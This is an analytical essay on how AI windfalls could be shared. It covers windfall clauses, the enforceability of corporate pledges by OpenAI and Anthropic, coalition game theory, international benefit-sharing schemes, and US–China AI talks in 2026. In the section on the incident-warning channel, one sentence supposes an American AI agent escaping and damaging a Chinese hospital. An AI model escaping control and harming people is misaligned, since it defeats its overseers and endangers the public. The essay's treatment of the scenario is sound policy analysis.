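If a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, it gives away nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion ($24 billion plus $464 billion), just under 10% of its profit.

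The early payments let everyone practise while the sums are small. They also make the pledge easier to enforce in court, since a company that has paid for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach even the 1% band.

The money goes to a distributor, which could be a fund whose experts choose the projects that do the most good, a trust that benefits everyone on Earth equally, or a fund that uses AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. If ten billion people shared $488 billion equally, each would get about $49 a year. A fund that concentrated on malaria could probably do more good, but fewer people would have a personal reason to defend the clause.

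### Why directors may sign

Directors have to act in the company's interest, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors' business judgement and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. The courts take guidance on size from the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The $488 billion payment falls just within that limit, but a company whose profits reached 10% of world output would exceed it, because it would owe 18% of those profits.

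O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it, even though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running a small company. Shareholders who object to a windfall clause would also have only about three years from the signing to sue.

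This argument is persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall, but it weakens as the windfall approaches. If a company had a 50% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in five years, the expected cost of signing would be about $1.4 trillion, and directors would struggle to present that as a modest gift. The legal case for signing is therefore strongest when nobody knows who will win. Even then, it shows only that the law allows directors to sign. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe calls it "a separate question" whether signing is in a company's economic interest.

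### Cheap to sign, expensive to keep

O'Keefe and colleagues get their expected cost of $649 million from a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year for ever from 2060. They count each year's delay after 2019 as a 10% reduction in cost:

1% × $488 billion × 0.9⁴¹/0.1 = $649 million.

On the day the windfall arrives, the same promise costs $488 billion/0.1, or about $4.9 trillion, roughly 7,500 times as much as before. The cost rises by a factor of 100 because a 1% chance has become a certainty, and by a further factor of 75 because the windfall is no longer 41 years away.

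The benefits of signing, by contrast, start at once. The pledge may please customers, attract staff and make governments less hostile. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. The two groups may differ in many other ways, so a pledge would probably save much less. But a developer with a $5 billion payroll would recover the whole expected cost of the pledge if signing let it pay its staff 1.3% less.

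Goodwill is worth much less to a company after the windfall, because by then it may need few human staff and its customers may have no alternative supplier.

### What the winner gains by refusing

A court that enforces a contract normally orders the losing side to pay what it owed, without a penalty on top. So a company that refuses to pay risks little more than having to pay later. Let q be the chance that a court eventually makes it pay in full. Paying is the better choice only if

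lost goodwill and legal costs ≥ (1 − q) × payment due.

If the company owes $488 billion and has a 90% chance of losing in court, refusing to pay would have to cost it at least $49 billion in goodwill and legal fees to deter refusal. If the chance of losing is 50%, the figure is $244 billion. These amounts recur every year.

Even a company that is sure to lose in court can gain by delaying. Suppose it drags the case out for five years and the court adds 5% interest a year, so that it pays $623 billion. At the 10% discount rate used above, that payment was worth only $368 billion on the day the company refused to pay, so the delay saved it $120 billion.

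The company may also be able to change q. If spending $20 billion on lawyers and lobbying cut its chance of losing from 90% to 80%, it would save an average of $49 billion on a single year's payment. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company in this position would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and legislators.

They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. If the company simply defies the courts, they reply, the survival of the rule of law is a much larger problem than their clause. That is true, but it means the clause is weakest once a company has the windfall it was written to share.

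The company has a better reason to pay if the government can seize it, but only while the state is stronger than the company. In 1946 a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government money for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

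#### Ways to owe less

A company might prefer to reduce its payment rather than refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues block some obvious ways of doing this. The clause can count the profits of every subsidiary, so moving money around the group doesn't reduce what the company owes. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed doesn't help either, because the sale price counts as profit.

It is harder to stop a company from spending the money before it becomes profit. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and had an operating loss of $693 million. By Mowshowitz's count, it has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. It could become extremely powerful while owing nothing under a clause based on profits.

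The clause could use the company's market value instead, since executives can't easily depress the share price without angering shareholders. The company might then owe a large sum in a year when it had no profits to pay with, but paying in shares would solve that problem.

### Four ways to bind the winner

A pledge can be a contract, a gift of shares, a transfer of control or a law. Each can fail quietly, long before anybody openly refuses to pay:

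| Way of binding | How someone could undo it | What would show it happening |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that beneficiaries can sue on | The company and the distributor agree to amend it, or the company delays and settles for less | The company's allies join the distributor's board; spending jumps as profits near a threshold |
| Shares handed over in advance | The company issues new shares cheaply, or creates shares with a prior claim on profits | The charity's percentage falls without a matching inflow of cash; a new class of shares ranks above its own |
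| Control held by a foundation or trust | The company captures the trustees, or other shareholders gain the power to overrule them | Trustees leave after disagreements; the trust never opposes management; the company changes its voting rules |
| Tax or public wealth fund | A later legislature repeals the tax, adds exemptions or spends the fund | Profits move abroad; lobbying rises; the government withdraws more than the fund's rules allow |

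People who have been promised a gift usually can't sue for it, because they gave nothing in return. American courts make an exception for promises to charities, so a distributor could probably enforce the clause. But the distributor also needs oversight, and usually only a state's attorney general, who has little incentive to act, can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them. That party could also have a veto over amendments, so that a distributor friendly to the company couldn't release it from its pledge.

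Shares handed over in advance, like Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, are hard to take back, so the beneficiaries don't have to force the winner to pay. But pledges that bind more firmly generally cost more to sign. Giving away 5% of a $1 trillion company costs its shareholders $50 billion today, compared with an expected $649 million for the clause.

Contingent convertible bonds are a cheaper compromise. The company gives the charity bonds now, and they turn into shares only if the company earns a windfall. But someone must still certify that the windfall has happened. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting signatories sell new investors preferred shares, which would have first claim on the windfall. This would reassure investors who fear that the pledge will reduce their returns. It would also give the company an easy way to shrink the gift, so the charity would need a limit on how many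 preferred shares the company could sell.

If a company sells new shares at a fair price and they make up a tenth of the enlarged business, the charity's 5% stake falls to 4.5% but keeps its value, because the company now has the cash from the sale. The charity loses when insiders or partners get shares for less than they are worth.

Control is useful mainly for protecting another pledge. A trust that chooses the directors can stop them from cancelling a gift, but it doesn't distribute any money itself. That protection also depends on what the trustees want, and they may get most of their information from the company.

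A tax does not require companies to sign anything. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that governments would probably enforce a tax better than a charity could enforce a contract, and that elected legislators have a stronger claim to decide where the money goes. They worry that the taxing country's own citizens would get most of the benefit, and that a tax would be much harder to pass once the company was rich. An existing tax would also be at risk of repeal. A company that expected to owe $488 billion every year would gain from spending $10 billion on lobbying if that raised the chance of permanent repeal by 0.2 percentage points.

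A fair tax could replace a windfall clause so that the company didn't pay twice. But the company would then have a reason to lobby for a weak tax to escape a strong pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have an independent body decide whether a tax was good enough to replace the clause.

A public wealth fund holds investments that a government owns on its citizens' behalf. Norway's fund, built from oil money, was worth more than $1 trillion in 2020. A fund that owned AI shares would receive part of the windfall automatically. But buying large stakes is expensive, and boards can resist with a "poison pill", a rule that penalises any buyer whose stake passes a limit, commonly as low as 10% to 15%. If the US government seized the shares instead, it might have to pay for them. Once the fund exists, the risk is that a later government will choose to spend the money.

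### How OpenAI replaced its profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors, and capped what they could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so the arrangement was effectively a windfall clause.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

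The exchange left the nonprofit with more money unless the company's payouts are extremely large. Suppose the caps had allowed investors and staff to receive a total of $1 trillion. If the company paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the caps, but 26% gives it $130 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $9 trillion under the caps, but 26% gives it only $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the company paid out about $1.35 trillion.

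At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays from the New York Times. Its percentage stake in OpenAI has probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold more shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, only about $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year, but it had owned its new shares for just two months or so and couldn't easily sell them.

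OpenAI didn't default, because no payment above the caps had fallen due. But the case shows that a company can renegotiate a windfall pledge before the windfall arrives, when investors want better terms and the beneficiaries don't yet know what they are giving up. It also suggests that outside supervision helps, since the attorneys general had the power to object and the public kept a large stake.

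OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 Charter. It would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is to success, and the rival would find it very hard to sue. OpenAI doesn't appear to have applied the promise to anyone.

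Altman has said that OpenAI won't sell shares to the public until it can make confident safety claims about its models, because public investors might push it to put their expectations before safety (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*). Investors could also push a company to put their expectations before a pledge to give money away. Staying private only partly avoids this pressure, since OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want returns too.

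### Anthropic's gifts and its trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale, it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. The fund received 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The fund first committed $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

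The fund could also get another 2% of the company if the share price passes about $124.50, which is 50% above the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) says only that the board "could" assign these extra shares, and in October Anthropic also hadn't said who would oversee the fund. So the fixed gift is fairly firm, but the extra shares, which would share a true windfall, depend on what a later board decides.

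Anthropic's staff have made pledges of their own. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee gives to charity, and one for each share a newer employee gives. Under the three-to-one match, an employee who gives up $1 sends $4 to a cause she has chosen. She gains if a donated dollar is worth more than 25 cents to her, that is, if her donation enmity is below 0.75. Without a match, she would gain only if she valued a donated dollar more than one she kept. TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion, but the actual amounts depend on the share price and on whether employees keep their pledges.

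The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. Anthropic says that the earlier pledges and the fund would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, worth more than $300 billion at $95 a share. The founders' pledge is good evidence of shared values, because it is expensive and voluntary, but it is weaker evidence that the money will arrive, because founders can change their minds until they hand over the shares.

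Anthropic also has a trust to protect its mission. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that five trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors can't dilute either power by buying more shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic justifies the founders' control by saying they are especially well placed to look after its mission, but it warns investors that their decisions may hurt the share price.

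This protects the pledges from shareholders, but not from the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears and the trust has the main say. For now, Anthropic's promises depend heavily on seven people not changing their minds. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance investors' interests against everyone else's, so Anthropic's legal form gives them room to favor either. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) calls this sort of latitude "wiggle room".

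Anthropic has already weakened one expensive promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had eased this policy to avoid slowing its development, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the share filing, where Anthropic says that slowing frontier development has to be an industry-wide effort.

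Anthropic could make this change because it had written the policy itself and nobody outside could hold it to the old version. The case doesn't show that it would also abandon its gifts. A pause could make a developer fall behind its competitors, while giving away shares costs its owners money but doesn't reduce its computing budget. The fund's first 5% is safer than the pause pledge was, because the shares have already been transferred. The later increases are more like the pause pledge, because the board will decide whether to make them when they have become expensive.

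## Sharing AI benefits and losses between states

A court may enforce a developer's windfall pledge, but usually no court can enforce a promise between states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for backing armed rebels and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. Arrangements between states must therefore be self-enforcing or rest on shared values.

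Most of the theory comes from economists who study environmental treaties. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) distinguishes the temptation to stay out of a treaty from the temptation to join and then cheat. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) argues that cheating can be harder to prevent than staying out, because a cheater can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating. But the temptation to stay out is enough to keep most coalitions small.

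### Why large coalitions fall apart

Suppose ten identical states each decide how much effort to put into preventing AI accidents that could spread across borders. Each unit of effort adds 1 to every state's payoff, including that of the state making it. Making x units lowers a state's own payoff by x²/2, so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. A state acting alone makes one unit, because any more would lower its payoff by more than it adds. If all ten do this, each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

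Now suppose m of them form a coalition and choose the effort that is best for its members as a group. A unit of effort is worth m to the group, so each member makes m units, while each outsider still makes one. A member gets

m² + (10 − m) − m²/2 = 10 − m + m²/2.

If one member leaves, it cuts its own effort to one unit, and each remaining member cuts back to m − 1.

| Members | Each member gets | A member would get by leaving |
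|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A state that leaves a coalition of m states gains (m − 1)(m − 3)/2. This is zero for a coalition of three and positive for any larger one, so three is the largest stable size. All ten states would be far better off if they all cooperated, but each would do even better if the other nine cooperated without it. The coalition of three achieves only about 12% of the extra benefit that all ten could create together.

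Harstad credits the small-coalition result to several papers, including Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In this version of the model, making effort more valuable doesn't help, because it raises the reward for joining and the temptation to leave by the same proportion. Adding states doesn't help either.

Real treaties are often much larger than the model predicts. Osmani and Tol point out that it can't explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Something in that treaty must have changed states' incentives to join.

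### What can hold a larger coalition together

A less demanding treaty can attract more members. If members of the imaginary coalition made only half the effort that would be best for the group, six states would join and contribute three units of effort each. Each would get 17.5, compared with 17 if it left and 11.5 in the more ambitious coalition of three. Harstad calls this possibility "modesty may pay", after work by Finus and Maus. The example suggests that a treaty requiring only basic safety tests could prevent more accidents than a strict one that few states sign.

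Members can also pay others to join. A fourth state would lose 1.5 by joining a coalition of three, while each existing member would gain 2.5, so the three could cover its loss. But each of the three could then do better by leaving. The four would get 56 in total but would need 62 to match what each could get by leaving alone, so no division of the 56 would keep all four in the coalition. Side payments between identical states work only if some of them have already bound themselves to stay.

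Payments are more useful when states differ. Suppose a safety law would cost a small country with large data centres $200 million a year and give it only $50 million of protection, but would save a bigger country $1 billion. If the bigger country pays the smaller one $300 million for every year the law is in force, both gain.

Excluding outsiders from something valuable is more effective. If members also get exclusive benefits worth 2 to each of them, a coalition of four becomes stable, since a member gets 16 and would get 15.5 by leaving. To keep all ten states in, the exclusive benefits would have to be worth at least 31.5 to each state, more than three times what a state gets when nobody cooperates. Access to advanced AI might be worth that much, though few things are.

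Trade restrictions can also give states a reason to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside the treaty, and governments later added a fund to help poorer members replace those chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the threat of restrictions works only if outsiders believe members will carry it out, and members have a reason not to, since a country that stops selling to an outsider loses those sales.

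Harstad describes a less obvious way to discourage countries from leaving a climate treaty. If one leaves, the others can sign a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They then put off investing in clean technology, because negotiators will soon demand deeper cuts from whoever has already invested. The extra pollution also harms the country that left, which gives members less reason to leave. This works only if the others would actually prefer a short agreement to carrying on without that country.

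### What a leading state could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and coordinate to keep outsiders from undercutting them, partly by denying outsiders advanced chips. This combines the two strongest tools from coalition theory, since the shared benefits act as a side payment and the chip controls leave excluded states worse off.

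#### Chips and computing power

A leading state might supply chips to win customers for its companies, gain help keeping chips from its rivals, and get other states to adopt safety rules. The recipient might accept those rules because it can't get equally good chips elsewhere. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty that would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation.

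Suppose American chips are worth $2 billion a year to a country and the attached safety rules cost it $300 million, leaving a gain of $1.7 billion. If China then offers chips worth $1.8 billion with no rules attached, the country will take China's offer. O'Keefe expects any such scheme to compete with less demanding offers from China. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right, the United States has leverage now but will lose some of it as China catches up.

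A recipient could cheat by taking the chips and then dropping the safety rules. O'Keefe warns that a scheme would be destabilising if a state could leave the agreement and keep what it had received. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering computing power through the cloud instead, because the provider can withdraw it and check that nobody is using it to train a dangerous model.

But this makes it easier for the leading state to cheat. American chip policy has already changed abruptly. One US rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes that could buy no chips, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration was preparing to replace it. A country that had passed expensive laws to earn better treatment under the old rule could have found that those laws no longer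 counted.

A supplier can withdraw cloud access if the recipient breaks the agreement, but a recipient can keep physical chips whichever side breaks it. Delivering the chips in instalments would divide the risk between them. If a country receives $200 million of chips a year for five years, it can leave with at most $200 million of chips after the first year, and it keeps those chips if the supplier stops delivering. A shared computing centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, would give recipients more control, although the host country could still seize it or cut off its electricity.

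Sharing chips could also make AI more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which gives the follower a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces the incentive to race.

#### Access to models

Giving other states access to AI services costs a leading state less than giving them chips, and its companies gain users. Some of this sharing happens without any agreement. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries. But a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access. A subsidy would reach many new users only if somebody also paid for electricity, phones and networks.

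A state that never planned to build advanced AI gives up almost nothing by promising not to misuse someone else's. It gives up much more if the supplier also bars it from developing competing models or requires it to use one company's cloud. Dennis and colleagues warn that such conditions could leave a country permanently dependent on foreign technology.

Suppose a health ministry saves $100 million a year by using an American model and would need two years to replace it. The American government could threaten to cut off access and demand concessions worth up to about $200 million. The ministry might have been safer with a slightly worse model that it could run itself. The ministry could also cheat, for instance by reselling its access or using the model's answers to train a copy, but the supplier can watch for this and close the account.

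Once a supplier publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, so the supplier can no longer withdraw the model or enforce safety conditions. Access through an international body could be a compromise. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers what such bodies could do to spread AI's benefits and manage its risks. The body would still need a supply of models, which the leading state could cut off.

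#### Money

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, such as AI, clean water or teachers. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government could use money, or monitored access to its best models, to secure agreements that benefit every state that signs. As with developers, a credible promise of money could also make rival states less desperate to win the AI race.

A self-interested government pays only for something it wants. It might pay a country that could build dangerous AI, host careless developers or help it enforce chip controls. A poor country with no AI industry has little to offer except its vote at the United Nations. The money therefore goes to countries with leverage, which are seldom the neediest.

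Governments are also unreliable donors. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and only five of 31 exceeded that in 2023. Each year's payment has to compete with spending on voters at home. Recipients can also break the agreement by repealing a safety law after the money arrives, but donors can prevent most of this by paying at the end of each year.

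An international fund that owned shares in AI companies would avoid the yearly budget fight. Dennis and colleagues discuss a version in which a group of governments buys shares along the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends abroad. The payments would grow as AI companies did, so the fund would insure poorer countries against falling behind. But the companies would be subject to the leading state's laws, and a state can lose the use of assets it clearly owns, as Russia did when Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves in 2022.

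### Nuclear technology, seabed minerals and virus samples

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual model for trading benefits for restraint. It recognises five states as nuclear powers. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material, and in return they can share in peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined, partly for the technology and also because a country that gives up the bomb benefits if its neighbours do the same.

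The treaty's history includes the kinds of cheating that O'Keefe worries about. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier states responded by forming a group to control exports. By 2008 India had become a valuable potential customer and an American partner, and that year the group exempted it from the main restriction. Exclusion is easiest to maintain against states that few others want to trade with.

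O'Keefe cautions that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Cutting off a state's uranium mainly affects its reactors and weapons, while cutting off its chips could also affect its hospitals and banks. This makes the threat stronger, but suppliers may be more reluctant to carry it out.

The United Nations took a more generous approach to the deep seabed. Its 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals there to be the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies would pay an international authority, which would share the proceeds. They would also have to make their technology available to the authority's own mining company. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on these terms. In 1994 governments dropped the compulsory transfer of technology, the limits on production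 and the duty to fund the authority's mining company. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

There was no commercial seabed mining in 1982, so nobody was giving up existing income. The states with the technology could still demand better terms, because there would be nothing to share unless they took part. A treaty to share AI profits would put the United States and China in the same position. The seabed case also casts doubt on the idea that states will agree to generous sharing simply because the windfall is far in the future.

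Poorer states get better terms when they have something richer states need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians were unlikely to get. Vaccine makers needed the samples, which gave Indonesia bargaining power. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a system in which companies that receive such samples sign contracts to provide something in return. For example, a vaccine maker can promise to reserve at least 10% of its output in a flu pandemic for the WHO, either donated or at an affordable price.

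No flu pandemic has yet tested those contracts, and the experience with Covid was discouraging. In 2021, during its own outbreak, India held back vaccine exports that the international programme supplying poorer countries was relying on. A contract can make a company liable for failing to deliver, but it can't stop a government from blocking exports. An AI agreement would face the same risk if, for example, a cyberattack made every country want the same defensive AI systems at once.

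### Pools for losses that cross borders

States could also share the cost of AI accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient can probably sue the local company, but it is much less clear whether the American developer owes anything. An international fund could pay the patient without settling that question first.

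The nuclear industry has such a pool. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in 2015, the country where an accident happens must first make about $400 million available. If that isn't enough, the other members contribute, mostly in proportion to the size of their nuclear industries. Half of this extra money is reserved for victims in other countries. A small country with no reactors can therefore get protection for almost nothing.

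Countries with large nuclear industries also have a selfish reason to join. The convention normally makes the plant's operator solely liable and limits lawsuits to courts in the country where the accident happened, so a company that sells reactors abroad is less likely to face an enormous foreign claim. No accident has yet required the members to contribute. The Soviet Union belonged to no such treaty when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the damage.

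The oil-spill funds that replaced the tanker owners' voluntary schemes have paid many claims. Companies must contribute if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year in a member country. The treaty requires each member to make this a legal duty, so a company that refuses to pay can be taken to an ordinary court in that country. Because companies pay the fund directly, a government can't quietly skip a payment in a difficult budget year. Governments still have to report which companies received oil, and some have been slow to do so.

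An AI fund could copy this by charging companies according to the computing power they run in member countries. But AI is far more concentrated than the oil trade. If American companies ran 70% of the computing power in the pool, they would pay 70% of every claim, even if the accident began in China. Like a developer that dominates a mutual, the United States would get little insurance for its money. It might still join to protect its companies from foreign lawsuits or to ensure that China also paid its share.

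*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that sudden crises can push governments to cooperate because the danger of delay is obvious, whereas slow, scattered harms such as environmental damage rarely do. States are therefore more likely to create a fund for AI-assisted attacks on power grids than for workers who gradually lose their livelihoods. The paper expects rivalry between the leading AI states to make either fund difficult to set up.

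### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to share its profits or losses. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue. Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The two governments held their first AI talks in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Including AI in trade negotiations gives each side a way to link it to tariffs, but a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks.

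Later that month both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

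The warning channel could be self-enforcing. If an American AI agent escapes and damages a Chinese hospital, China may think it is under attack, and the United States would much rather admit to an accident than face retaliation. Sending a warning also takes little effort, though a government might delay one to avoid embarrassment or hide a weakness. By mid-November the channel wasn't yet working, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the governments were relying mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

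Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's state news agency, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. It is at best a shared intention, and a state that broke it could deny having promised anything.

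Both countries are also building separate partnerships. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and preventing the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration resembles the core of Chips for Peace but emphasizes security and markets rather than sharing benefits. None of the partners is a low-income country, as one would expect if states choose partners for what they can offer.

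China objected to closed and exclusive groups and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This position also serves China's own interests, because it would have more influence in the United Nations than in a group led by the United States. Trump has said that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

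Existing promises to share benefits are small or vague. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits among its principles and promises support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In 2024 an American partnership pledged $100 million to expand AI skills and access in developing countries, or about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people living in extreme poverty.

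### Sharing as a matter of justice

Many people object to starting with what a leading state gains by sharing. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) starts instead with the unequal world in which companies develop AI and governments regulate it. If that inequality is unfair, a bargain that reflects each state's power will probably be unfair too. A poor country might accept 1% of the gains from a deal because it would otherwise get nothing, but its acceptance doesn't make the split just.

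One argument from justice is that people who share the risks of AI should also share its rewards. A farmer in Malawi who never uses AI could still die in a pandemic that someone used AI to start. The companies building AI didn't ask her permission, and most of their profits will go to people much richer than she is. On this view, she has a claim to some of those profits, whether or not her government can do anything for the United States in return.

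Another argument for sharing is need, since a thousand dollars makes far more difference to a family living on two dollars a day than to a shareholder in California. O'Keefe bases much of his case for Chips for Peace on American interests, but he also calls using AI's gains to lift the whole world economy "a moral imperative". Dennis and colleagues also argue for self-determination, meaning that countries should be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to their own values. Cash alone wouldn't achieve that if every important decision about AI were still made abroad.

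These views lead to different designs. Suppose the United States has $10 billion a year to share. If it wants security, it will spend most of the money on countries that make chips, host data centres or might otherwise side with China, and it will stop paying if they break its rules. If it wants to help those in greatest need, it will give most of the money to the poorest people and attach few conditions. A government concerned with self-determination would also give recipients a large say in how the scheme works. O'Keefe supports this partly for practical reasons, since recipients know best which offer would persuade them to join.

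States rarely transfer this much money to each other for reasons of justice. Most rich countries miss the UN's aid target, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. But governments still have a duty even when they neglect it. Five countries exceeded the target though no court could have forced them to, and it is hard to explain all of their giving as an attempt to gain influence.

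Justice also affects whether a bargain lasts. Indonesia withheld its virus samples partly because it thought the existing system was unfair, even though a breakdown in sharing could have harmed Indonesians too. A model in which every state accepts any deal that leaves it slightly better off would not account for such a refusal.

The two approaches conflict most sharply when a recipient's government breaks a safety rule. If the leading state then stops sharing, poor families lose money because of a decision they had no part in. The leading state could limit this conflict by attaching safety conditions to chips and the most powerful models while continuing to send cash directly to the families.
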